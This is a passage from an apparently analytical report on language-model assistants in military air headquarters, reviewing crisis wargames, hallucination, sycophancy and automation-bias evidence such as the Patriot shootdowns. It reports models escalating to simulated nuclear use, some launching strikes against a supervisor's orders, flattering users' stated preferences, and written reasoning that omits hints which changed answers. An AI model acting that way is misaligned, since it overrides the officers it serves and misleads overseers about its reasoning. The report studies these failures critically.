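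| Statement in the draft | What can settle it |
|---|---|
| The fighters will reach C with 0.8 tonnes left | A new calculation from fuel, distance and wind |
| C has room for twelve aircraft | C's latest report, if it is recent enough |
| All eight will have landed by 14:40 | Speeds, distances and the interval between landings |
| They can fly again tonight | Partly records of crews and weapons at C, partly an estimate |
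| The enemy is unlikely to attack C today | An intelligence officer's judgement |
| The smaller fuel margin is acceptable | The commander's decision |

The model writes all six statements in the same confident tone. Developers can show the difference by linking each figure to its record or calculation and leaving the last two lines for a named officer to complete. Software can also check every number in the draft against the tool's output, but it cannot check statements about the enemy's intentions this way. Most of the published evidence on how models handle such questions comes from crisis games.

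### Crisis games

The best-known early experiments date from 2024 and used models that are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues had models act for eight fictional countries, which chose from 27 actions in response to each other over 14 simulated days. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all five models escalated at first and that their escalation followed no predictable pattern. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalation and that violent or nuclear actions were rare.

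In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. Later accounts have overstated their result. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, writes that the models were "significantly more aggressive" than the experts. Lamparth and colleagues wrote that the models' responses "can be more aggressive", as quoted by Touchent (2026) in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*.

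Newer models have produced similar results. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested twelve, including OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3-mini. They reported that some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and that better reasoning did not make this less likely.

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both models announced an intention and separately chose an action from a list that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when losing. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole difference. Two of the three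 all-out nuclear wars began by accident, through a rule that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put single questions to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the rate at which models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8% for ERNIE to 23% for GLM, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose "no escalation" most often, in 58% of answers, but it also chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9%. Calling it either cautious or aggressive would therefore be misleading.

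The gap between Payne's 95% and these much lower rates is smaller than it looks, because the 95% is a share of games and the lower rates are shares of answers. An average game in Payne's tournament involved about 31 choices. If a model had an 8% chance of selecting a nuclear option each time and the choices were independent, it would select one at least once in 92% of such games. This explains only part of the difference, because real choices in a crisis depend on each other, and Jensen and colleagues count threats as well as use.

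These rates don't predict what would happen in an air headquarters. The models acted for national governments or advised them, and they chose one action from a fixed list, with no staff or lawyers to check it. Touchent told the model in the prompt that its leaders expected it to win, and under the rules, launching guaranteed victory without retaliation. Payne calls his own scenarios "deliberately artificial". An assistant that drafts options for officers has a different task, and an air commander in a conventional war usually has no nuclear weapons to release.

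The games show that a model that is restrained in one test may not be in another, and that a deadline may be enough to change its choices. Since air headquarters always work to deadlines, they should test assistants under time pressure and on their own kinds of problem. Jensen and colleagues recommend repeating each question, shuffling the order of the options, changing the countries involved and checking whether the options leave out an answer the model would otherwise give.

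### Invented facts

A language model produces likely text, which may be false, so it can complete a sentence about spare parts at Base C even when it has no record of them. Retrieval is the best remedy, provided the assistant shows the source passage beside each claim and leaves a blank where it finds none.

Most of the evidence comes from civilian work. Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford University tested legal research tools in 2024 and found that products with retrieval gave false or wrongly sourced answers to 17% to 33% of questions. GPT-4 without retrieval did so for 43%. Newer models may do better, and the Air Force reported no hallucinations in DASH 3. However, a tool can still cite a real document that does not support its claim.

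Retrieval also fails if the stored document is fictional. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case in which exercise staff invent a missile strike. One AI assistant summarises it, a second turns the summary into a briefing, and a third finds the briefing and recommends an urgent response. The exercise label is lost during this process, so the officer sees three consistent reports that are all based on one invented event.

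Something similar happened without AI in November 1979, when a recording of a simulated missile attack spread beyond the headquarters of North American air defence and fighters took off. Built-in checks exposed the mistake in under six minutes. The article proposes origin labels that stay attached to every copy, exercise permissions that expire, and trials in which staff insert false reports. These precautions are sensible, but the article gives no results showing how many false reports they would stop.

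### Answers that change with the wording

Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, and at least four agreed for 67%. Some disagreement was to be expected, because the researchers changed the order of the options each time and used a temperature setting that allows answers to vary, but a staff officer who asks only once would not see it.

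Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's decisions. Touchent asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to launch a nuclear strike on a country it was already certain to defeat, and it launched in 40% of 30 runs. When the prompt also told it to write all its analysis in English, it launched in 93%. When the prompt was still in English but told it to reason in Japanese, it launched in 37%. This matters for an alliance whose staff work in several languages, although five of the nine models in the study launched in most runs whatever the language.

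The practical remedy is to ask the question several times, varying the wording and the order of options, and show the officer how much the answers differ. If the assistant recommends C for the eight fighters in three runs and B in two, the officer has a reason to look more closely. Repetition can reveal instability, as it did for Jensen and colleagues, but it can't show which answer is right, because a model may give the same bad answer every time. Lowering the temperature makes repeated answers more alike, but they can still change when someone rewords the question.

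### Agreement and explanations

Developers train assistants partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In 2023 Sharma, Tong and colleagues found that five assistants gave the same argument more favourable feedback when users said they liked it. A colonel who writes "I want to send everything to C, give me the options" may therefore get three options that all favour C.

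The colonel should ask for the options without stating a preference, then ask in a separate session for the best case against each. Tests like Sharma's change only the stated preference, so leaving it out removes that influence. But a headquarters can't remove every preference, because the assistant needs the commander's intent to rank the options. In one of Payne's games, Claude's instructions included the phrase "this opportunity may not come again", and Claude repeated it as a reason to threaten a strategic nuclear strike. An officer who reads such a reason in a draft should check whether it came from the evidence or from the original request.

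A well-written explanation is also weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 by adding hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. An accurate warning from a model may also have no effect on its decision. In Payne's tournament, Claude wrote that it might be "under-weighing the risks" of escalation and then escalated sharply on the same turn.

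Officers can test the assistant's explanation by changing one input and asking again. If the draft recommends C because of its parking space, they can tell the assistant that C has room for only two aircraft. If the assistant still recommends C for all eight, parking was not the basis for the recommendation. Researchers use the same method, and the experiments with hints and with reasoning in Japanese show that it can reveal influences an explanation leaves out. However, it takes time and tests only the inputs that somebody thinks to change.

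### Berthier and other military assistants

Most military language models began with office work. The U.S. Army's *Army launches Army Enterprise LLM Workspace* (2025) lists press releases and personnel descriptions among the workspace's uses. The workspace also wrote that announcement. France's Ministère des Armées offers a secure assistant called GenIAl.intradef to all its civilian and military staff.

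The French Army has developed a separate model for staff officers, named Berthier after Napoleon's chief of staff. It summarises information, retrieves operational data and helps officers draft courses of action, while commanders make the decisions, according to Defense News' *France to test its own AI-powered battlefield command in June NATO exercise* (2026). Berthier is the basis of the Arcadia command system, according to a report in the newspaper Les Echos cited by Minval Politika's *Франция создает собственный военный ИИ в качестве альтернативы Maven*. France is building Arcadia as an alternative to Maven, partly because of concerns about relying on Palantir. Mistral AI, Thales and Airbus are among the companies involved.

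France tried Arcadia in exercises in Romania and at home before announcing a test with allies at NATO's Coalition Warrior Interoperability Exercise in Poland, from 8 to 26 June 2026. That exercise mainly tests whether different countries' systems can exchange data, so success there would provide little evidence about the quality of Berthier's drafts. Neither France nor NATO appears to have published results on Arcadia's data exchange with allied systems or on the quality of Berthier's drafts.

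French industry makes much larger claims for command-post AI. According to Theatrum Belli's summary of a report by a French defence industry association, ten operators using Thales's ANTICIPE assistant rivalled a headquarters of about a thousand people in a NATO exercise in October 2023. The summary does not define "rivalled". A headquarters of that size also does many things that a ten-person team could leave out of an exercise, so the comparison needs far more detail before it could justify staff cuts. The same report warns that generative AI can hallucinate.

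American experiments with planning and wargaming have also produced few public measurements. Defense.info's *Training as the Key Proving Ground for AI Enablement* (2026) reports that AI made wargames faster and let planners explore more options, and cites work at the US Army's Command and General Staff College. In October 2026 the Army announced that its III Armored Corps had tried AI tools in a planning exercise with British and Polish partners.

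### The Oxford Brookes wargame

NATO held its own experiment at Oxford Brookes University in England, which Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* calls the first of its kind for the alliance. Commanders, academics and companies connected new AI tools to the Maven Smart System and used them in Winter Storm 2030, a scenario of Russian aggression in the High North. Forces News' *Nato wargame trains army of AI agents to counter Russian aggression* covered the experiment on 30 November 2026.

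In one recommendation, the assistant advised keeping an AWACS radar aircraft away from a Russian bomber and an approaching destroyer, and moving it higher and farther back, under the protection of a British Type 45 destroyer. Staff can check parts of this with geometry. A radar at 9,000 metres can detect ships out to a horizon of about 390 km, and climbing to 10,000 metres adds about 20 km. If the aircraft also moves back 60 km, it loses coverage of about 40 km of sea in front of it. The commander has to decide whether the aircraft's safety is worth that loss.

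Captain Justin Cobb, a naval aviation officer, gave the assistant a detailed prompt for three military response options. In 45 seconds it produced a six-page warning order, which alerts units to a likely task. Cobb estimated that the formatting and wording alone would have taken him two days. The gain is plausible because orders follow fixed formats, which a model can copy well. But it is one officer's estimate from an exercise, and the article does not report how long anyone spent checking the six pages or how many errors they found.

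Overnight, engineers from the company Levato also built a tool that writes new orders from an existing one, passes them to simulation software and turns the results into tasks for troops. Building it in one night left almost no time for testing, and an error in the first order could carry through to every task. Cobb said that NATO would still need to train subject matter experts, who could use AI as "a tool and not a replacement". An officer who has never written a warning order would find it much harder to notice what is missing from one.

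## How people handle machine recommendations

When a tool drafts an order or ranks options, a person should catch its mistakes before anyone acts on them. How well people do this depends on the software, their training, their workload and how often the tool has been right before. The evidence comes from accidents with older automated weapons and from experiments, most of them civilian.

### How a reviewer goes wrong

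Suppose a planning tool recommends a northern route for the aircraft attacking a fuel depot, and an officer approves it although a report on the same screen places a missile battery there. Researchers call this an error of commission, because the officer acts on a bad recommendation. In an error of omission, the tool gives no warning about the battery, and the officer assumes the route is clear. Omissions are harder to prevent because there is nothing on the screen to check. The officer would have to search for threats as if the tool did not exist, and would lose the time the tool was meant to save.

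Both errors are forms of automation bias, which can persist despite a great deal of contrary evidence. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) gives the example of the British Post Office, where managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of people who ran local branches had stolen money than that the accounting software was faulty. The software's errors led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 people.

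People who have to approve something repeatedly can also start doing so without thinking. Military Times' *The military's fabled 'human in the loop' for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026) describes a medical machine that often stopped with an unexplained error message, and the operator had to press a key to continue. Operators did this dozens or hundreds of times a day, and the messages rarely mattered. When a real malfunction occurred, one operator kept pressing the key and gave the patient repeated overdoses.

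Long monitoring causes a different problem, in which people lose track of the situation. Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years of work on the US Army's air defences, explains why in *Patriot Wars*. Operators who supervise a machine have less to do from minute to minute but more indicators to watch, and few people can stay alert for hours when nothing unusual happens. An Army general described the job to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". If something goes wrong after a long quiet period, operators notice it late and need time to work out what is happening.

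People also reject good advice from machines, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, note that people distrust a system more after it fails, even if it is normally very reliable. If a tool is right 95% of the time and an officer working alone is right 80% of the time, an officer who ignores the tool for 100 decisions will make about 20 errors instead of 5. But losing trust after one error is sometimes reasonable. In DASH 2, a single flaw caused at least two thirds of one tool's invalid recommendations, so an operator who had seen it once had good reason to expect it again. The officer needs to know whether the cause of the error is still present, which is seldom clear from the error alone.

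### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it identifies and ranks threats, and a person must approve each shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless a person stops it.

Patriot's engineers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a 1970s system designed to intercept incoming nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Almost anything Safeguard detected there would have been hostile. Patriot operates in lower airspace, which friendly and enemy aircraft share, so it has far more opportunities to confuse them. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it instructed crews not to use the automatic mode. Crews began to use it in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles arrived too fast for people to handle each step. Hawley says the Army came home too pleased with the system and began to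 rely on it. He warned of the dangers in a 1992 paper, but the Army did not change course. Kahn and colleagues report that by 2002, automatic engagement was the default in the Army's written guidance.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning from a mission over Iraq, killing two airmen, named in Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025) as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams. The Patriot system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the battery crew's rules allowed them to fire in self-defence.

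Commanders then ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until somebody returned a launcher to ready, which would give people a second look at each target. Some days later, a Patriot radar reported a false ballistic missile track, which investigators later traced to electromagnetic interference. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The missile flew towards the false track, switched on its seeker, homed in on a US Navy F-18 and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

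The two crews seem to have made different mistakes. Kahn and colleagues write that in some of the incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed a shot at a misidentified track, which is an ordinary error of commission. In the F-18 case, the director gave an order without knowing or remembering how the system would respond. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew they had engaged an aircraft.

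By his count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements in that war hit friendly aircraft. The system also apparently destroyed nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. Allied aircraft so outnumbered enemy missiles that even a low misidentification rate was dangerous, for the same reason that most of a classifier's alerts can be false when hostile aircraft are rare.

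Investigators disagreed about who or what was to blame. An Army board thought the tactical director had enough evidence to abort the missile in flight, and recommended a reprimand. Hawley considers this unfair because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. The Army's own inquiry criticised that training for emphasising rote drills over critical thinking. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software poorly suited to the mission, as Kahn and colleagues report. It also concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that the force had no good way to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors, according to SpaceNews.

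In *Machine Failing* (2024), Jeffrey Ding instead traces the malfunction to a gap between the soldiers who used Patriot and the contractors who wrote its software. He argues that a better organisational culture in the Army could not have prevented it. His argument is a useful corrective, since vigilance cannot stop a radar from producing a false track. But the false track did not have to lead to a launch. According to Hawley, the launch happened because the standby rule left the automatic mode on and the director misunderstood what an order to make ready would do.

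### How the Navy handles Aegis

The Navy's Aegis system protects ships with much the same technology. It can also identify a threat and fire without human input, or be set to leave these steps to people, but the Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors help to identify each aircraft even when the system could do so automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft might be malfunctioning. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army's rules favoured the machine's decisions, whereas the Navy's favoured decisions made by people.

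The Navy's approach did not prevent disasters. The error in the 1988 *Vincennes* shootdown was the opposite of the Patriot error, since Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing.

In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. The crew of the downed jet survived. Houthi forces in Yemen had been firing missiles and drones at American ships there. The cruiser's screens showed the jets as "unknown", and its crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

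Breaking Defense (2025) reports that investigators blamed the ship's captain most, but also found that people throughout the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. In a statement quoted by Janes, the Navy cited too little joint training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of "forceful backup", meaning that nobody challenged the decision strongly enough. The equipment was also at fault, and the Navy later spent $55 million correcting deficiencies in Aegis.

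A manual that encourages scepticism evidently does not guarantee that crews will be sceptical 33 years later. These cases also do not show which service's approach is safer. A fair comparison would need to count the aircraft each system tracked and the correct decisions its crews made, as well as the accidents.

### Experiments with aircraft identification

Horowitz and Kahn tested how people use advice on a simple military task. They recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each and some features partly or fully hidden.

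After answering, most participants received a suggestion from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the suggestion was right.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answers after about 20% of the AI's suggestions. The rate rose to 25% for people with a moderate background and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as beginner's overconfidence, in which people who learn a little about AI come to trust it, then see its limits as they learn more. Participants who got every practice aircraft right also changed their answers less often after AI advice, 18% of the time compared with more than 25% for those who got none right.

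However, changing an answer can be the right choice, because the advice may be correct. Participants also found the task very hard, identifying an average of 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, or 53%, when guessing would give 50%. Someone who is almost guessing has good reason to listen to an adviser described as well tested. The curve therefore shows which people relied more on the AI, but they did not necessarily rely on it too much.

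In May 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment with future Army officers at the US Military Academy at West Point. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares 236 cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's answer against the picture.

| | Cadets | General public |
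|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, share of all trials counted | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated share of trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected correct AI advice, share of all trials counted | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were about half as likely as the public to make an error by following the AI. Their training may explain this, but they were also better at the task, knew more about AI and took the survey three years later. Kahn and colleagues adjusted the estimates in the third row for practice scores, AI background and other factors, and the difference remained. They acknowledge that they cannot prove training caused it.

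The last row needs more caution. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But the 236 cadets had five easy rounds each, four ninths of them with AI advice, which makes about 524 trials, and random advice on a two-way choice would contradict the cadet in only half of these. Kahn and colleagues counted 516, so they seem to have included trials in which the AI and the cadet agreed. A cadet who kept a correct answer may then have been counted as rejecting correct advice. If so, the true rejection rate is well below 44%. The figures for wrong advice are more reliable, since they count only people who changed a right answer to a wrong one.

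The study also could not measure errors of omission, because participants could correct an answer only when the adviser had made a suggestion. The AI was wrong about half the time, far more often than an air force would accept from a tool. An officer who has seen a tool succeed several hundred times in a row may behave differently from a cadet who has used one for ten rounds.

### When a pair does worse than one

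Adding a person to a good tool does not always improve the result. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The review expresses differences in standard deviations so that results on different tasks can be compared.

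On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted person would beat about 74% of unassisted people. But the pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner working alone. Which partner was better mattered greatly, as two of the experiments show.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
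| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. In one of their examples, bird watchers could correct the AI's mistakes and accept its help on hard pictures. In another, people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they often replaced the AI's right answers with wrong ones.

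The same team's October 2026 update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) in *AutoAnalysis*, covers 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects could be used for the second comparison. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors. Even so, the update found the same pattern as the earlier analysis, and nearly all of its studies were new.

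In DASH 3, 97% of the best tool's plans were valid, compared with 48% of people's. If both figures held in a real headquarters, reviewers would be like the people judging hotel reviews, and their changes might make the average plan worse. Battle managers may be more like the bird watchers on problems they know well.

Average accuracy is also a poor measure of a military reviewer's value, because the experiments mostly count every error equally. A reviewer who spoils several adequate plans but stops one attack on a school may be worth having, even though the average score falls. An officer can also know things missing from the tool's data, such as news of a closed airfield from a phone call an hour ago.

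It therefore seems better to divide the work than have a person repeat all of it. For the fuel depot, software can calculate fuel and timing while an officer concentrates on whether the depot also supplies a hospital. The 2026 update found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory because those experiments may differ from the rest in other ways, and the 2024 review found only three experiments that set the division of work in advance.

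### Fifty hours of options

Reviewers can check only what they have time to read. Take the 6,000 options that a single company's tool produced in an hour during DASH 2. At 30 seconds each, one person would need

6,000 × 30 seconds = 180,000 seconds = 50 hours

Even twenty reviewers would need two and a half hours to check every option. A battle manager with three minutes can check six, so the program's ranking determines which options the commander sees. If the best plan is fortieth on the list, nobody will consider it, however carefully they check the top six.

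Staff can test the ranking after an exercise by drawing options at random from the part of the list that nobody read. If 5% of those options deserved a place near the top, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of including at least one, and one person could read it in half an hour. During the battle, the program could at least show the best option of each kind, such as attacking, jamming or avoiding the missile battery, instead of six versions of the same attack.

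### A better tool and a worse check

As a tool improves, the people checking its recommendations find fewer faults and may stop looking for them. Kahn and colleagues' West Point study cites a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Operators in DASH said their trust in the tools grew during the experiments.

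The numbers below are invented, but they show what this could do to a check. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations a month.

| Situation | Faulty recommendations | Share the reviewer catches | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tool, careful reviewer | 30 | 80% | 24 | 6 |
| Improved tool, trusting reviewer | 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Improved tool, careful reviewer | 3 | 80% | 2.4 | 0.6 |
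| Tool fails in new conditions, trusting reviewer | 30 | 30% | 9 | 21 |

Missed faults fall from 6 to about 2 between the first row and the second. The headquarters gets better results and has no obvious reason to worry. But the reviewer now catches about one fault a month instead of 24, so nearly all the improvement comes from the tool.

The last row shows the danger. If the enemy changes its tactics or a software update introduces a fault, the tool may again make 30 errors a month. The reviewer, still expecting it to be right, misses 21 of them, more than three times as many as when the tool was new. A headquarters that counts only errors that cause visible harm would learn of this too late, so it needs to measure separately what share of the tool's errors the reviewer catches.

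### Which remedies have evidence behind them

Many designers display a confidence score with each recommendation. In the 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, this made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. One possible reason is that the scores mislead people. A score of 90% helps only if recommendations with that score are right nine times in ten under present conditions.

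People respond to signs of reliability, whether or not they are accurate. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested (8.5% against 4.6%), although both kinds of adviser were equally likely to be wrong. It may be more useful to tell the officer what the recommendation lacks than to show a score of 74%, which gives no hint of what to do. If nobody has entered a weather forecast for the target, for instance, the officer can then look for one.

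The evidence on explanations is mixed. They made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but the 2026 update found that people gained more from AI when its output came with an explanation. The newer studies used generative AI, whose explanations may be easier to understand, though the comparison does not prove that the explanations caused the gain. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on another review by Romeo and Conti (2025), advise designers to make users verify the output. They warn that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust. A good explanation should therefore give the reviewer something to check. For the building at Minab, the date of the last confirmed observation would have helped a hurried officer more than a paragraph on its military value.

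Officers can also write down their own answer before they see the machine's, which gives them something to compare with the recommendation and may reveal an option the software left out. Both aircraft experiments used this order for every participant, so neither tested whether it reduces errors, and some participants still changed right answers to wrong ones. The method also takes time, and people may defend their first answer too stubbornly. The *Vincennes* crew formed their own view, and it was wrong. When the two answers differ on an important target, the staff should look for a third source of information instead of automatically preferring either.

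Training with planted errors has a stronger rationale, because it makes faults frequent enough that people keep looking for them. Airport security services similarly insert images of weapons into X-ray scans. Planted errors would also let a headquarters measure the catch rate in the table. With only three real faults a month, it would need most of a year to judge its reviewer, but 20 planted ones would usually distinguish someone who catches 80% from someone who catches 30%. The staff must mark the planted errors securely and remove them before any order goes out.

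Some field evidence on such training comes from Patriot, and it is not very encouraging. After 2003, the Army added incidents like the shootdowns to its courses and taught crews to question the system's identifications. Hawley writes that similar incidents still occurred in later tests of software upgrades, especially when events departed from the script. He attributes this partly to courses that were still too short and to postings that moved people on before they became expert. Crews who have practised two famous accidents may learn to recognise only those, so instructors need to keep inventing new faults.

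Slowing the approval of grave decisions does not always prevent mistakes. The F-18 was shot down under a rule that did this. The standby order added a step but no information, and the person who spoke the words that completed the step meant "prepare," but they led the machine to fire. A pause helps if the reviewer uses it to consult a source that the software did not have, and if nothing happens until the reviewer explicitly approves the attack.

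After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless Air Force controllers approved each shot. The shootdowns ended, and Patriot fired no more missiles in that war. But Hawley points out that the restriction also took Patriot out of the fight, since ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for anyone to ask permission. Luckily, Iraq fired no more of them. By contrast, staff planning an attack on a building usually have hours or days before the aircraft take off, so a second officer has time to examine recent images of the building without first seeing the software's recommendation.

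## What decision support changes in a headquarters

A second officer can check a target properly only if the headquarters provides enough time and people. Planning software could free up both, but commanders may use them to attack more targets, or may cut staff. The officers who use the software do not control these choices, and improving its display will not change them.

### Where the saved hours go

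Assigning aircraft to missions takes 12 to 18 hours in the American air tasking cycle. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, estimate that software could do the assignment in minutes, and that the whole step might take a few hours with review. The system does not exist yet, so nobody has measured the saving. They write that a similar tool for ammunition supply could give staff time either to react faster or to examine more options.

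How a headquarters uses the time that software saves affects how many mistakes get through. In this invented example, preparing a target takes three staff-hours to collect the data and one to check it, until software cuts the collection to half an hour. Two per cent of the files contain a serious error. A one-hour check catches half of these errors. If staff also spend the two and a half hours saved on checking, they catch 80%.

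| Use of the saved time | Staff-hours a day | Targets a day | Checking per target | Errors missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software | 200 | 50 | 1 hour | 0.5 |
| More checking | 200 | 50 | 3.5 hours | 0.2 |
| More targets | 200 | 133 | 1 hour | 1.3 |
| Fewer staff | 75 | 50 | 1 hour | 0.5 |

If the headquarters prepares more targets, the staff miss more than twice as many errors a day as before. A quality report would show no decline, because accuracy per target stays the same.

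An air force cannot always turn saved staff time into more missions, because it soon runs short of aircraft, crews, bombs or tankers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco expect a similar limit in the US Army, where faster targeting will leave artillery units out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up too. On an ordinary day, staff may therefore spend some of the saved time on checking. The pressure to attack more targets is probably greatest when weapons are plentiful and ready, as on the first day of a campaign.

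The best military evidence comes from the strike on the school at Minab. According to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, CNN reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon's targeting systems had marked some Iranian target records as outdated and in need of review before the strike, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" while the military rushed to build target lists, and that the decision contributed directly to the strike. US officials neither confirmed nor denied the report.

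Bloomberg's sources said that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale intelligence and that it did not. Both accounts could be right if the databases contained warnings that Maven did not repeat. Neither account proves that AI caused the haste, since commanders might have rushed the opening strikes without it. If CNN's sources are right, the warning was given and somebody with authority overrode it. A rule that kept flagged targets off the list until someone had rechecked them might have prevented the strike.

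Software could also let commanders decide later, with more recent information. The target list now closes 36 hours before the flying day begins, because each late addition forces changes throughout the plan. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco recall that during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, General Tommy Franks was repeatedly frustrated by having to wait three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had become urgent. Faster replanning would have helped him. It would also leave staff less time to vet late additions, so it is safest for targets they have already vetted.

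### Filling empty posts or cutting them

Many air headquarters already have too few people, which is the strongest argument for using software to do more of the work. Meeuwissen describes the JFAC as "often undermanned" and says that many allies find it increasingly hard to recruit, train and keep personnel. Staff who plan by hand already don't have time to examine every option. Meeuwissen doubts that software could replace entire sections of a headquarters, but thinks it could make up for missing staff in routine work and large calculations. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that a 2005 Air Force Institute of Technology dissertation found that manpower limited the production of the US air tasking order.

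Using a tool to do the work of an empty post removes nobody's expertise. It is fair to compare the tool with the tired staff a headquarters has, rather than the full staff on its organisation chart. The danger is that the air force later treats the vacancy as permanent or cuts remaining staff. Probasco and colleagues warned in 2025 that assumptions about speed could pressure commanders to "do more with less".

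Suppose 20 planners can plan 200 sorties a day by hand, and six can plan the same number with software. If the software fails, those six can plan about 60 sorties a day, provided they still know how to do it by hand. A commander might accept this if the 60 cover air defence and the most urgent attacks. But the commander should set the minimum number of sorties in advance and keep enough trained people to plan them without the software.

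Central Command's civilian-harm team is a military example of losing people who might notice an error. It shrank from ten people to one, though SAN reports that officials later refilled a handful of the posts. No account suggests that software had taken over the team's work, so the case is weak evidence about AI. No armed force appears to have published a measurement of how well a staff plans by hand after software has made it smaller.

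### Whether junior planners become experts

Even a full staff may lose the ability to plan by hand. The clearest measurement of such a loss comes from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies, which are camera examinations of the bowel, at four Polish centres that began using AI to detect growths in late 2021. They compared examinations done without AI before and after it was introduced. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 procedures, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

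Before the centres adopted AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of unaided examinations (226 of 795). Afterwards, the rate in unaided examinations was 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. But this was an observational study, and something else may have changed at the same time, such as the doctors' workload. According to Rogelberg (2025), the result surprised Marcin Romańczyk, who conducted the study, and he suspected overreliance on the AI.

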